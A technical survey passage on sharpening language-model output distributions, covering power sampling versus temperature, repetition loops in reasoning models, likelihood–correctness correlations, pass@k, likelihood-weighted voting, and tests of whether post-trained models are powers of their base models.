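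Ordinary sampling rarely produces texts above the turning point, which had a combined probability of less than 0.5 percent. Sharpening can quickly make them more common. Raising the distribution to the power 2, for example, would multiply the odds of the repetitive continuation against the sensible one by $e^{60}$, or about 10²⁶.

### How rare noise can take over a sharpened distribution

Even a perfect model's most likely text can be bad. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ possible abstracts, all equally good, and training data in which a small share of the abstracts come from a set of ten bad texts. If that share is one in a trillion, a perfect model gives each bad text a probability of 10⁻¹³ and each good abstract about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Each bad text is then far more likely than any single good one, although ordinary sampling would produce a bad text only once in a trillion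 draws.

The same numbers show how suddenly a power distribution can fail as α increases. At α = 1.5, the good abstracts still have more than 99.9 percent of the probability. The two groups have about equal probability at α = 1.7, and at α = 2 the bad texts have more than 99.99 percent. If the bad texts start with different words from the good abstracts, sampling at a per-token temperature of 1/4 would almost never produce one, because it makes their first tokens even rarer.

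Yoshida and colleagues also describe a kind of noise that sharpening removes. Suppose a model writes good 100-word stories but misspells each word with probability 1/10. An ordinary sample has ten errors on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none, but the most likely story has no errors. Sharpening helps when the noise consists of many different small mistakes that are individually unlikely, and harms when a few fixed bad responses compete with many different good ones. Long reasoning can contain noise of the first kind, such as scattered arithmetic slips, and of the second, such as a stock refusal or a bare guess.

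### Whole-text normalization in open-ended writing

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues also compared per-token temperature with a sampler for the power distribution. Their sampler drew text from the model as usual and accepted each draw with a probability proportional to $p(y)^{\alpha-1}$, which gives exact samples. To avoid the likelihood trap, it first discarded every text with a likelihood above the turning point. In crowdworkers' ratings of nearly 10,000 texts, this sampler did worse than per-token temperature, top-k sampling (which keeps only the *k* most probable tokens) and top-p sampling. One reason may be that the cutoff was the same for every prompt and removed nearly half of the samples for some prompts.

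In a second experiment, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues paired texts sampled at temperature 0.7 with ordinary samples of the same total likelihood, and raters preferred the low-temperature texts. Low temperature must therefore do more than raise total likelihood, and it probably also helps by avoiding individual tokens that are very unlikely. For example, a text of 30 tokens with a log-probability of −1 each has the same total as a text with 28 tokens at 0 and two at −15, but the two tokens at −15 are bizarre choices. The power distribution gives both texts the same probability, while a low temperature almost rules out the second.

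Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, tested the effect of normalization without raising anything to a power. Standard top-k and top-p sampling remove unlikely tokens at each step and rescale the remaining ones to sum to one. The global version removes the same tokens but rescales only once, over all complete texts. The two differ by the product of the shares kept at each step:

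$$p_{\text{local}}(y) = \frac{p(y)}{\prod_t c_t}, \qquad p_{\text{global}}(y) = \frac{p(y)}{C},$$

where $c_t$ is the total probability of the tokens kept at step $t$, and $C$ is the total probability of all texts made only of kept tokens. If a 500-token text keeps 95 percent of the probability at every step, the product is about 7 × 10⁻¹². Local normalization divides by this number and so raises the text's probability enormously. A text that stops early, or that repeats itself with near-certainty, gets a much smaller boost.

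The researchers approximated the global version with Metropolis–Hastings, using 500 proposals per sample, on four Pythia base models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They scored the results with MAUVE, which measures similarity to human text. For the largest model, top-p sampling at 0.95 scored 0.49 with local normalization and 0.17 with global, and top-k sampling with *k* = 100 scored 0.38 with local and 0.06 with global. With no tokens removed, the two versions are the same distribution, so chance alone produced the difference between their scores of 0.59 and 0.53. Global normalization gave shorter and more repetitive text in most settings.

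Gareev and colleagues conclude that the distortion from local normalization may be useful. They tested small models generating text without a prompt, and they note that global distributions might improve as models do. Global sampling can do better than local sampling on mathematics. Karan and Du's sampler beat low temperature on MATH500, and other groups reproduced that result.

### Loops in recent reasoning models

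Repetition became less common as models grew and instruction data improved, but it returned with models that write long chains of reasoning. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. It counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. All the models looped at low temperature. The rate was 76 percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 37 percent for the 32-billion-parameter version. Several ordinary instruction-tuned models looped very little.

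Distilled models looped more than their teachers. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of its responses, and its teacher, QwQ-32B, in 4 percent. Pipis and colleagues attribute this to what the smaller model fails to learn. For example, a teacher might take the right next step with probability 0.7 and restate a known fact with probability 0.3. If the student can't distinguish the right step from four others, its training loss is lowest when it gives each of the five steps a probability of 0.14 and the restatement 0.3. Greedy decoding then restates the fact every time. At temperature 1/4, the student restates it 81 percent of the time.

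In this example, the student gives moving on a total probability of 0.7, but that probability is split among five steps, so sharpening favors standing still. The rise in repetition on AIME under power sampling suggests that sharpening whole sequences could make this worse. Raising the temperature removed most loops, but the students' responses were still longer than the teacher's, so Pipis and colleagues regard it as a stopgap. Larger models looped less, and the strongest current models may rarely loop.

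### Likelihood and correctness at four levels

Repetition and empty replies are easy to spot, but it is harder to tell whether the likelier of two sensible solutions is more often right. *When are likely answers right?* is the most extensive test of this. It covers the base and post-trained versions of seven models, which are Qwen3 in four sizes and Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math and Olmo3-7B in one size each. The six benchmarks are MATH500, GPQA, HumanEval, IFEval, MedQA (medical exam questions) and three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

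Four of the eight decoding methods act on single tokens: low temperature, top-k, top-p, and a rule that drops every token below a fixed probability. The other four are beam search, best-of-N by likelihood, Power-SMC and the sampler from Ji and colleagues. The study uses four comparisons to test whether higher likelihood goes with more correct answers.

| What varies | Result |
|---|---|
| The question, within one benchmark | mostly positive, strongest on MATH500; negative on IFEval for base models |
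| The setting of one decoding method | likelihood nearly always changes, but accuracy rises about as often as it falls when likelihood rises |
| The decoding method | no consistent relation |
| The response, for one question | centered on zero, except for a positive average on MATH500 |

The first result depended on the benchmark and on whether the model was post-trained, but hardly on the decoding method. Post-trained models had mostly positive correlations. On IFEval, their correlation was small but positive, while base models had negative correlations that were often large.

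The near-perfect correlation on MATH500 looks stronger than it is. To compute it, the researchers sorted responses by likelihood into ten equal groups and compared the groups' averages, which removes most of the scatter between individual responses. Rank correlations over individual responses showed the same pattern but were weaker.

The IFEval result has no settled explanation. The paper suggests that base models may have seen too few examples of instructions being followed. Length could also matter, because a short reply has a high total likelihood but fails an instruction to write at least 300 words. However, replacing the total likelihood with the average per token hardly changed the rank correlations within benchmarks, so length is probably not the whole cause.

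No decoding method reliably beat temperature 1/4 across all the benchmarks, even with each method's best setting chosen in hindsight. The power samplers found more likely text, but it was not always correct more often. Methods that act on single tokens often produced text that was less likely but more often correct.

A training experiment gave similar results. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 base models on samples the models had generated for half of each benchmark's questions, then tested them on the other half. Training on power samples often helped on MATH500. Results on the other benchmarks were mixed, and training on low-temperature samples often worked better. Tomihari and Sato did not compare the two kinds of samples in their distillation experiments.

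All of these responses had a limit of 3,072 tokens, and the post-trained Qwen3 models ran with their long reasoning mode off. With that mode on, many responses reached the limit before giving an answer. The correlations are therefore weak evidence about models that reason for tens of thousands of tokens.

### Why a correlation across questions does not help to choose an answer

A sampler moves probability only among responses to the same question, so a correlation across questions can't guide it. Huang and colleagues' pooled histograms had the same weakness. Suppose a model gives four responses to an easy question and four to a hard one.

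| Question | Right responses | Log-likelihood of each | Wrong responses | Log-likelihood of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | −20 | 1 | −18 |
| Hard | 1 | −62 | 3 | −60 |

The most likely response to each question is wrong, whereas a response picked at random is right half the time. Yet over all eight responses, the right ones have a higher average log-likelihood (−30.5) than the wrong ones (−49.5). This correlation across questions is still useful for deciding which answers a person should check.

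*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared correct and wrong responses both across all questions and within each question, using 64 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. It measured the difference in log-probability between the chosen answer letter and the next most likely letter. Across all questions, this margin exceeded 10 nats for 82.0 percent of correct responses and 76.2 percent of wrong ones, a difference of 5.9 points (95 percent interval 1.6 to 9.9). Within questions, the average difference was −1.4 points (interval −5.0 to 2.2). This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' rerun, where power sampling gave no gain on GPQA, although the margin concerns the answer letter rather than the whole response.

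The letter's probability is such a weak sign of correctness because the reasoning has already determined the letter. Even in responses that disagreed with the model's most common answer, the median margin was at least 20 nats. Bahuguna also cites a test of the reasoning by Iwase and colleagues, who cut responses short and regenerated the rest. Correct responses led back to their original answer more often than wrong ones did in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Unlike the likelihood of a single response, this measure combines the probabilities of all the wordings that lead to the same answer.

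Likelihood can help distinguish right from wrong responses to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of one right and one wrong response to the same question, using nine instruction-tuned models and four benchmarks. The response with the higher average likelihood per token was right in 59.0 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the model was asked afterwards whether each answer was correct, the response with the higher probability of "yes" was right in 62.3 percent of pairs.

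The conflict with the centered-on-zero result is smaller than it seems. For a question that the model gets right half the time, 59 percent corresponds to a rank correlation of only about 0.16. Two of the four benchmarks in Taubenfeld and colleagues' test were mathematics, where *When are likely answers right?* also found a positive average. Counting pairs also gives the most weight to questions with many right and many wrong responses, whereas averaging correlations weights questions more equally.

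The within-question correlations in *When are likely answers right?* also come from 32 responses sampled at temperature 1/4, which already removes most unlikely text. Likelihood may help distinguish sensible text from nonsense in ordinary samples without showing which sensible solutions are correct. That would explain why low temperature alone produced most of the gain in Karan and Du's experiments and power sampling added less.

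### When sharpening should help and when it should harm

Sharpening should help most on tasks that a model has largely mastered, but the evidence for this is a correlation. Across models, methods and benchmarks, the link between likelihood and correctness was stronger where accuracy was higher, with a correlation coefficient of 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones. Within individual questions, likelihood and correctness also tended to correlate more positively when more of the 32 responses were right, but the spreads overlapped widely. Loops were also more common on harder problems. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51 percent of its responses to the hardest AIME problems and 13 percent of those to the easiest.

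We can only infer that sharpening will raise accuracy on such tasks, because most of these measurements compare questions or benchmarks rather than measure the effect of sharpening. The covariance identity implies that gains shrink as accuracy approaches 100 percent. Sharpening probably helps most on tasks that the model usually gets right but sometimes fails because of scattered errors.

Tasks with one short answer should also suit sharpening better than open-ended ones. Yoshida and colleagues found that most of the prompts for which LLaMA-7B's most likely reply was not empty asked for a single fact, while the most likely replies from Alpaca and Guanaco tended to be empty for open-ended requests. These results concern only the most likely reply, so extending them to moderate exponents is an inference. A short final answer is also not enough to make a task suitable. GPQA answers are single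 letters, but the reasoning before them can take many forms, and likelihood applies to all of it. Whether a program can check the answer doesn't affect a sampler that uses only likelihood, but it helps researchers find out whether sharpening worked.

Comparing responses of similar length removes one known bias, which is toward short outputs. Stahlberg and Byrne tested this in translation, on sentences short enough to make the extra computation feasible. Exact search scored 27.2 BLEU without any constraint and 37.9 when they fixed the length to that of the human translation. Beam search scored 37.0. Banning translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence did not remove the bias, because the search then favored translations only slightly above that limit. Extending these translation results to mathematical reasoning is an inference. Equal length also doesn't prevent repetition, as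 the ratings of 30-token texts showed.

The best-measured harm from favoring likely text is in open-ended writing by older and smaller models, where both human ratings and automatic scores fell. The evidence is less direct for base models following instructions, because the negative correlation on IFEval is across questions and does not prove that sharpening worsens the answers to any one question. The covariance identity gives the condition under which more sharpening lowers accuracy on a question, but applying it requires knowing which responses are correct.

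## Results with many samples: coverage, voting and diversity

If a program can check the answers to a question, it is enough for one of many sampled responses to be correct, and pass@k measures how often at least one of k responses is. Without such a program, the usual method is majority voting, which returns the most common final answer. Power sampling can improve pass@k on a problem while making majority voting less accurate.

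### pass@k under power sampling

For independent samples, pass@k on a single problem depends only on the probability $C$ that one response is correct:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - C)^k .$$

Sharpening can raise the average of $C$ over a benchmark and still lower pass@k. Suppose it raises $C$ from 0.6 to 0.9 on one problem and lowers it from 0.1 to 0.01 on another. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rises from 35 to 46 percent, but pass@16 falls from 91 to 57 percent. The model almost always solved the first problem within 16 attempts even before sharpening, so the gain there adds almost nothing to pass@16 and doesn't offset the loss on the second.

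Karan and Du found no such loss. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, their sampler had a higher pass@k than the GRPO model for every $k$ above 1, and a higher pass@k than the base model until the two curves met at large $k$. They reported similar curves for GPQA and for HumanEval, where they lowered α to 1.67 because that value did slightly better at small $k$. The GPQA curve is weak evidence because models can guess the answers to multiple-choice questions, and *INFUSER* (2026) leaves multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k curves for that reason. Emara and colleagues, using their draft-model sampler with an 8B Llama model, also found pass@k at or above the unsharpened model's for $k$ above 1.

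Zhang and colleagues got a less favorable result with Qwen3-4B-Base, using eight runs per problem. Power sampling solved 400 of the 500 MATH500 problems at least once (pass@8 of 80.0 percent), and ordinary sampling solved 408 (81.6 percent). Power sampling solved two problems that ordinary sampling missed, and ordinary sampling solved ten that power sampling missed. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 percent of the time. Power sampling did raise pass@1 by 2.4 points, so it mostly improved reliability on problems that ordinary sampling could already solve. On the 120 AIME problems, with 16 attempts per problem, a variant that revised text only where a predictor predicted that the base and GRPO models would differ solved 29, against 36 for ordinary sampling.

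The results disagree partly because the baselines differ, as with single attempts. Karan and Du compared their sampler with plain sampling, which started 25 points behind and needed many attempts to catch up. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary samples already used a lower temperature and top-p. Neither experiment shows power sampling solving more MATH500 problems than the base model, given enough attempts.

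The effect of sharpening also depends on the exponent α. Talwar and colleagues measured pass@k on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training it toward the power distribution. Pass@k fell as α increased, but at α = 1.5 and large $k$ it was higher than for the original model. They conclude that mild sharpening brings out correct reasoning that the model rarely samples. This result comes from one model trained with one random seed, but the effect is easy to reproduce in a hand calculation. For example, a problem might have one wrong response with probability 0.10, one correct response with probability 0.02, and 880 nonsensical responses with probability 0.001 each.

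| Exponent | Probability of a correct response | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 0.020 | 48% |
| 1.5 | 0.045 | 77% |
| 4 | 0.002 | 5% |

As with accuracy in the earlier example of nonsensical responses, a small exponent helps and a large one harms.

Karan and Du used α = 4 and saw no such collapse. One possible reason is that their sampler does not converge. Runs that stop near their different starting points will return more varied responses than exact sampling from the power distribution would.

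Pass@k curves for sequential Monte Carlo need separate caution because the samples may not be independent. Talwar and colleagues found poor pass@k for Power-SMC, but they computed it from the particles of a single run, since repeating the whole run for each sample would have taken too much compute. Particles from one run share ancestors, so Ahmadi and colleagues instead call the share of problems with at least one correct particle "oracle coverage". Their gentler resampling rule raised oracle coverage in 13 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

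### How a vote can fail while accuracy rises

With enough samples, majority voting returns the model's most probable answer. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if some wrong answer has more total probability than the correct one, the probability that voting fails approaches 1 as samples are added. The result of voting therefore depends on the correct answer's lead over the most probable wrong answer, and sharpening can reverse that lead even as $C$ rises.

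Suppose a model can reach its final answer by 38 reasoning paths. One wrong path has probability 0.30. Two correct paths, which end in the same answer, have probabilities 0.20 and 0.15. The other 35 paths have probability 0.01 each and end in 35 different wrong answers. Squaring the probabilities (α = 2) gives 0.09 for the first wrong path, 0.04 and 0.0225 for the correct ones, and 0.0035 for the other 35 combined, for a total of 0.156.

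| Final answer | Base model | Power, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (one path) | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Correct (two paths) | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 35 stray answers | 0.35 | 0.02 |

Sampling from the power distribution makes a single response more likely to be correct and raises pass@8 from 97 to 98 percent. But it also changes the result of a vote over many samples from the correct answer to the wrong one. The stray paths lost a third of the total probability, and most of it went to the wrong path because that was the most likely single path.

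### Nine tests of likelihood-weighted voting

*More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* looked for this failure in three models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on three benchmarks: BigCodeBench (1,140 programming problems), a slice of LiveAoPSBench (498 competition mathematics problems) and a subset of PHYSICS (503 university physics problems). For each problem, the researchers sampled eight responses at temperature 1 and compared several ways of choosing among them. The "power" version weights each response's vote in proportion to $p(y)^{\alpha-1}$, with α = 4, so that with enough samples each answer gets the share it has under the power distribution. Because identical programs are rare, for code they replaced counting with a method that picks a response similar to many of the others.

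| Benchmark | Model | One response | Equal votes | Power-weighted votes | Repaired weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | Nemotron-4B | 17.5 | 24.4 | 22.5 | 24.6 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 34.4 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 37.7 |
| | Ministral-8B | 29.1 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 34.9 |
| LiveAoPSBench | Nemotron-4B | 21.5 | 34.1 | 15.7 | 33.1 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 59.2 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| | Ministral-8B | 44.2 | 50.2 | 46.4 | 51.6 |
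| PHYSICS | Nemotron-4B | 18.9 | 23.9 | 16.9 | 23.6 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4 | 72.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| | Ministral-8B | 36.0 | 43.2 | 39.3 | 43.7 |

Power weights lowered the score in seven of the nine settings, by up to 18.5 points. They still beat a single response in seven.

Eight samples are too few to estimate a vote under the power distribution. At α = 4, each response is weighted by $p^3$, so one that leads another by just 2 nats of log-likelihood gets about 400 times its weight. The published diagnostics suggest that a single response decided nearly every vote. In a setting whose numbers match Ministral's on LiveAoPSBench, the weights raised the correct answer's average share from 43.3 to 46.4 percent, but its average lead over the strongest wrong answer fell from 13.2 points to −7.2. The strongest wrong answer must then have averaged 53.6 percent, which leaves nothing for any other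 answer. The vote was also right on 46.4 percent of problems, the same as the correct answer's average share, as it would be if one response took all the weight in each vote. So these tests mostly compare a vote among eight responses with picking the likeliest of the eight. They are good evidence against using $p^3$ as a voting weight, but weaker evidence about voting over true power samples.

The researchers checked their weighting against repeated sampling on 1,118 multi-step questions from the MoreHopQA benchmark. On 99.55 percent of the questions, a weighted vote among the eight final particles of one Power-SMC run gave the same answer as an equal-weight vote among eight separate runs. But those particles came from a power sampler, whereas the nine main tests reweighted ordinary responses. The questions were also easy, with accuracy around 91 percent.

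Ahmadi and colleagues found that voting usually beats drawing one particle by weight. This does not conflict with the points above, because they counted all votes equally and did not compare their results with a vote among ordinary samples.

### One exponent, very different effects

*More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* gives two causes for the losses. The first, which it calls coverage mismatch, is the effect in the 38-path example. Power sampling reweights each path separately, while a vote adds up all the paths to an answer. The second is dose mismatch, meaning that the same exponent changes the distribution of responses far more for some problems than for others. If typical responses to a problem differ by 1 nat, α = 4 multiplies their odds by about 20, but if they differ by 20 nats, it multiplies them by $e^{60}$. For exponents just above 1, the KL divergence from the base model to the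 sharpened one is approximately $(\alpha-1)^2/2$ times the variance of the log-likelihood. At α = 1.1, a standard deviation of 2 nats gives a divergence of 0.02 nats, and one of 10 nats gives 0.5. Total log-likelihood usually varies more among long responses, so a fixed exponent probably tends to sharpen most where the reasoning is longest.

The proposed repair, Relative-Rank SoftSat, replaces each response's likelihood with its rank $u$ among the responses to the same problem, scaled so that the likeliest has $u = 1$. The weight is then proportional to

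$$\exp\left(\beta\left[1 - \big(1 - \min(u/m,\, 1)\big)^2\right]\right),$$

before limits that keep any weight from straying too far from the average. Ranks are on the same scale for every problem, which fixes the dose. The expression in brackets stops growing at $u = m$, so the top few responses get equal weight and none can dominate.

With the published settings ($m$ = 0.75, β = 1) and eight responses, this weighting is close to an equal vote. The least likely response gets a weight of 0.75 and the three likeliest get about 1.15 each. The scores are also close to those of equal votes, with five gains of up to 1.5 points, one tie and three losses of up to 1.0. The repair mainly avoids the damage, although the paper's abstract presents it as outperforming standard multi-sample inference. Larger sets of responses may support stronger weights. For Ministral on BigCodeBench, the best β rose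 from 0.25 with four responses to 2 with 32, although the researchers picked each value after seeing the scores.

### Sharpening answers instead of paths

Another remedy is to add up the paths first and sharpen afterwards. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, split each response into a reasoning trace $z$ and a final answer $a$. They raise the total probability of the answer to a power:

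$$m(a) = \sum_z p(z, a), \qquad p^{\text{ans}}_\alpha(a) \propto m(a)^\alpha .$$

In the 38-path example with α = 2, the correct answer has a weight of 0.35² = 0.1225, the wrong one has 0.09 and the stray answers have a combined 0.0035. After normalizing, the correct answer has probability 0.57 and the wrong one 0.42. Answer-level sharpening like this never changes the ranking of answers, so it can't reverse the result of a large vote. As α grows, all the probability moves to the most probable answer. Majority voting also approaches this answer as the number of samples grows, so it is the extreme case of answer-level sharpening, and both fail when the most probable answer is wrong.

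For a whole-number exponent $K$, one can sample from this distribution approximately. $K$ independent traces all lead to a given answer $a$ with probability $m(a)^K$. The method generates $K$ traces and then writes a single answer token by token, multiplying the next-token probabilities that the model gives after each trace. If one trace gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a second gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the products are 0.54 and 0.04, and the first token's probability becomes 0.93 after normalization. Like per-token temperature, this method chooses each token without accounting for how the rest of the answer could continue. On programming problems, Arzhantsev and colleagues tried a correction that takes more computation. Where the method produced readable code both with and without the correction, the programs differed only in wording or layout.

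The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen3 reasoning models with a limit of 8,192 tokens. HumanEval+ is HumanEval with stricter tests, and LiveCodeBench uses recent programming-contest problems.

| Model | Benchmark | One sample | MH power sampling | Vote of 32 | Answer-level, K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | MATH500 | 70.9 | 69.4 | 84.8 | 84.0 |
| | HumanEval+ | 84.3 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 92.7 |
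| | LiveCodeBench | 26.6 | 30.3 | 27.4 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH500 | 84.5 | — | 93.2 | 92.4 |
| | HumanEval+ | 84.0 | — | 85.4 | 87.8 |
| | LiveCodeBench | 29.6 | — | 30.9 | 34.3 |

Voting did best on mathematics, where a program can check whether two answers are equal. It did worse on code, because equivalent programs rarely match as text and so split the vote. The token-by-token method can combine traces without comparing finished programs. With the 4B model, it took 3 minutes per HumanEval+ problem, compared with 115 for MH sampling. With the 8B model, MH sampling took more than four hours per prompt and never finished.

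Some of the gain over a single sample is probably unrelated to sharpening. The 4B model solved only 29 percent of MATH500 with a limit of 2,048 tokens, so many responses must have reached the limit before finishing. A set of 32 responses is more likely than a single one to include some that finish.

### What pass@k can and cannot show about diversity

Karan and Du used pass@k to quantify diversity. Pass@k falls if sharpening drives the probability of every correct response to a problem close to zero, so it does detect one kind of diversity loss. Karan and Du also cite the spread of their samples' likelihoods, but that spread pools responses to 500 different questions and would be wide even if the sampler gave the same response every time it was asked a given question.

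Pass@k is the same for a model with one correct solution and a model with twenty, as long as the total probability of a correct solution is the same. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) makes this point about post-training, and it also applies to power sampling. Suppose a problem has one common correct solution with probability 0.40, ten rare correct ones with 0.02 each, and forty wrong responses with 0.01 each. Power sampling with α = 2 raises accuracy from 60 to 98 percent and leaves pass@16 at practically 100 percent, but it reduces the expected number of different correct solutions among 16 samples from 3.8 to 1.4.

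Diversity can also increase with little change in pass@k. On GSM8K, *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* tested a method that picks ten dissimilar solutions, as judged by numerical representations of their text. When the method selected for diversity alone, the share of correct solutions fell from 68.2 to 50.2 percent, but pass@10 fell only from 92.5 to 91.5 percent.

A high pass@k also reveals little about reliability. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes reporting Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ per attempt. Pass@k is a weighted average of this quantity over all τ:

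$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\, \text{Cover@}\tau \; d\tau .$$

At $k = 1$, pass@k gives every level of reliability τ equal weight. At $k = 256$, about 92 percent of the weight falls on values of τ below 0.01, so two samplers can have nearly the same pass@256 even if one solves most problems nine times out of ten and the other one time in fifty. To find out whether a sampler preserves different ways of solving a problem, researchers have to count them, for example by grouping correct responses by meaning. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* describes a score based on such a count, UCC@k. If two models have equal pass@k, UCC@k is higher for the one that spreads its correct responses over more distinct solutions.

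## Comparisons of post-trained models with powers of their base models

Two models can match in accuracy, pass@k and diversity and still give different responses. The exact-power claim is about the probabilities of individual responses, which anyone with the weights of both models can compute directly. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that compares these probabilities for whole natural-language responses. The closest tests used chess moves, product recommendations and final answers to mathematics problems, and all of them gave evidence against the post-trained model being a simple power of its base model.

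### The slope test and the order test

Suppose the post-trained model $q$ is the base model $p$ raised to the power α and renormalized. For two responses to the same prompt, the normalizer cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{\log q(y_1) - \log q(y_2)}{\log p(y_1) - \log p(y_2)} = \alpha .$$

Every pair of responses must therefore give the same slope, except pairs that are equally likely under the base model, which must stay equally likely. The slope test checks this. The order test is weaker and checks only whether the more likely response in each pair is still more likely after training.

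If a base model gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its power distribution at α = 2 gives them probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The table compares this distribution with two other models that training might produce.

| Trained model | Slope, first and second response | Slope, second and third | Slope, first and third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66, 0.24, 0.11 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
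| 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 | 1.06 | 4.80 | 2.71 |
| 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | −2.45 | 4.80 | 0.76 |

The model in the second row passes the order test but is not a power of the base model. The model in the last row fails both tests, and no positive α fits it.

Per-token temperature never changes the ranking of tokens at a step, so if a post-trained model and its base model have different top tokens after the same text, the post-trained model can't be the base model at a lower temperature. Zhang and colleagues found different top tokens at about 4 percent of positions. A sequence-level power can change the top token, as in the earlier three-response example, so these differences are compatible with the exact-power claim.

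### How to run the test on real responses

The responses should come from both models, sampled at temperature 1 without top-p. If training raised one response's probability from 0.01 to 0.9, twenty draws from the base model would miss it 82 percent of the time, and the plot would then leave out the biggest change. Each model can score a given response in a single pass with no sampling error, so any scatter around the line beyond rounding error is a real departure from a power of the base model. Each prompt needs its own intercept because the normalizer differs between prompts.

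Differences in length can produce a straight line by themselves. If the base model averages −0.2 nats per token and the trained model −0.1, a response of 100 tokens has log-likelihoods of about −20 and −10, and one of 1,000 tokens about −200 and −100. These points lie on a line of slope 0.5, even if the models disagree about every pair of responses of equal length. Dividing by length does not fix this. If a response has $T$ tokens, the exact-power formula becomes

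$$\frac{\log q(y)}{T} = \alpha\,\frac{\log p(y)}{T} - \frac{\log Z_\alpha}{T},$$

so the intercept now varies with length. It is better to keep the totals and compare responses of similar length.

Formatting is a further problem. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) measured the divergence between RL-trained models and their base models at each token position and found the largest differences at the opening. A trained model that always starts with the same phrase would fail the slope test for that reason alone. Strictly, this does refute the exact-power claim, but it shows little about how the model reasons. Researchers can get around it by giving both models the same opening and testing only what follows. A power distribution remains a power with the same α after any fixed opening, since

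$$p_\alpha(u \mid s) \propto p(u \mid s)^\alpha$$

for an opening $s$ and a continuation $u$.

The test also needs a positive control. A model trained successfully at α = 4 with Power-RLOO, the method of Talwar and colleagues, should show slopes near 4. Plotting correct and wrong responses in different colors would help identify a model optimized for a correctness reward instead, because the optimum for that reward appears as two parallel lines of slope 1, one for each color.

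### Chess moves, recommended products and final answers

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, came closest to running the slope test. They pretrained small language models on human chess games, fine-tuned them on reasoning traces made of chess moves, and then trained them with GRPO on puzzles that have a single best move. For a 50-million-parameter model, they estimated the probability of every legal move by averaging over 128 reasoning traces. They then subtracted the average log-probability in each position to remove the normalizer, and fitted a line through the origin.

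| GRPO step | Slope over all positions | Share of variance explained (R²) | Median slope per position (middle half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 1.03 (0.89–1.16) |
| 250 | 1.07 | 0.60 | 1.12 (0.94–1.29) |
| 750 | 1.13 | 0.56 | 1.18 (0.99–1.38) |

The slope rose during training, so the model became sharper on average, but the fit got worse. Shen and colleagues also looked for the exponent that brings the starting model closest to the trained one in KL divergence. At step 750, the best single exponent was 1.35, and it removed only 17 percent of the difference between the two models. With a separate exponent for each position, the median reduction was 49 percent, and the middle half of the exponents ranged from 1.14 to 2.81.

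The chess result is good evidence against a single exponent for move choices, but it doesn't settle the exact-power claim. A move's probability is a sum over many reasoning traces, so raising the distribution over whole responses to a power need not raise the distribution over moves to a power. Estimating probabilities from 128 traces also adds noise, which lowers both the slope and the fit. That may explain why the line already left a third of the variance unexplained at step 50, when training had barely changed the slope. The later drop in the share explained, from 0.68 to 0.56, is harder to attribute to noise. Training also started from a fine-tuned model, not a base model.

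Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, provide an order test on complete responses, using language models that recommend a product to an online shopper by writing a three-token code for it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on customers' purchase histories, then used GRPO to reward it for naming the product each customer chose next. The office-supplies catalogue has only 3,459 products, so they could compute the exact probability of every possible response. All responses have the same length and format, so neither can distort the comparison.

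Raising the base model's probabilities to a power would leave every product's rank unchanged, so the share of customers whose next product is among the model's top 500 would also stay the same. That share fell from 52.8 to 47.7 percent, and 22 percent of the correct products that had been in the top 500 dropped out. The entropy of the distribution over products also fell, from 6.0 to 3.1 nats, so training both concentrated the distribution and reordered it. This rules out the exact-power claim for that model, but not per-token cooling, which can change the order of multi-token responses.

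The claim about ranks fit the same data better. Correct products that the starting model ranked first stayed first 87 percent of the time, but those it ranked between 11 and 50 fell from a median rank of 26 to 44. Chen, Yang and colleagues attribute this drop to GRPO penalizing plausible products that a customer happened not to choose. In mathematics, a penalized answer is normally wrong, so the amount of reordering may be different there.

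Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, tested whether training raises a model's final-answer probabilities to a power, using Qwen3-0.6B and held-out MATH problems. They drew 64 responses per problem, using half to find the starting model's most common answer and the other half to measure probabilities. On 121 problems, the most common answer was wrong but the correct one had also appeared. Raising answer probabilities to any power above 1 makes the most common answer more common, but after 100 steps of training with correct rewards, its share on these problems fell from 28 to 11 percent and accuracy rose by 49.9 points.

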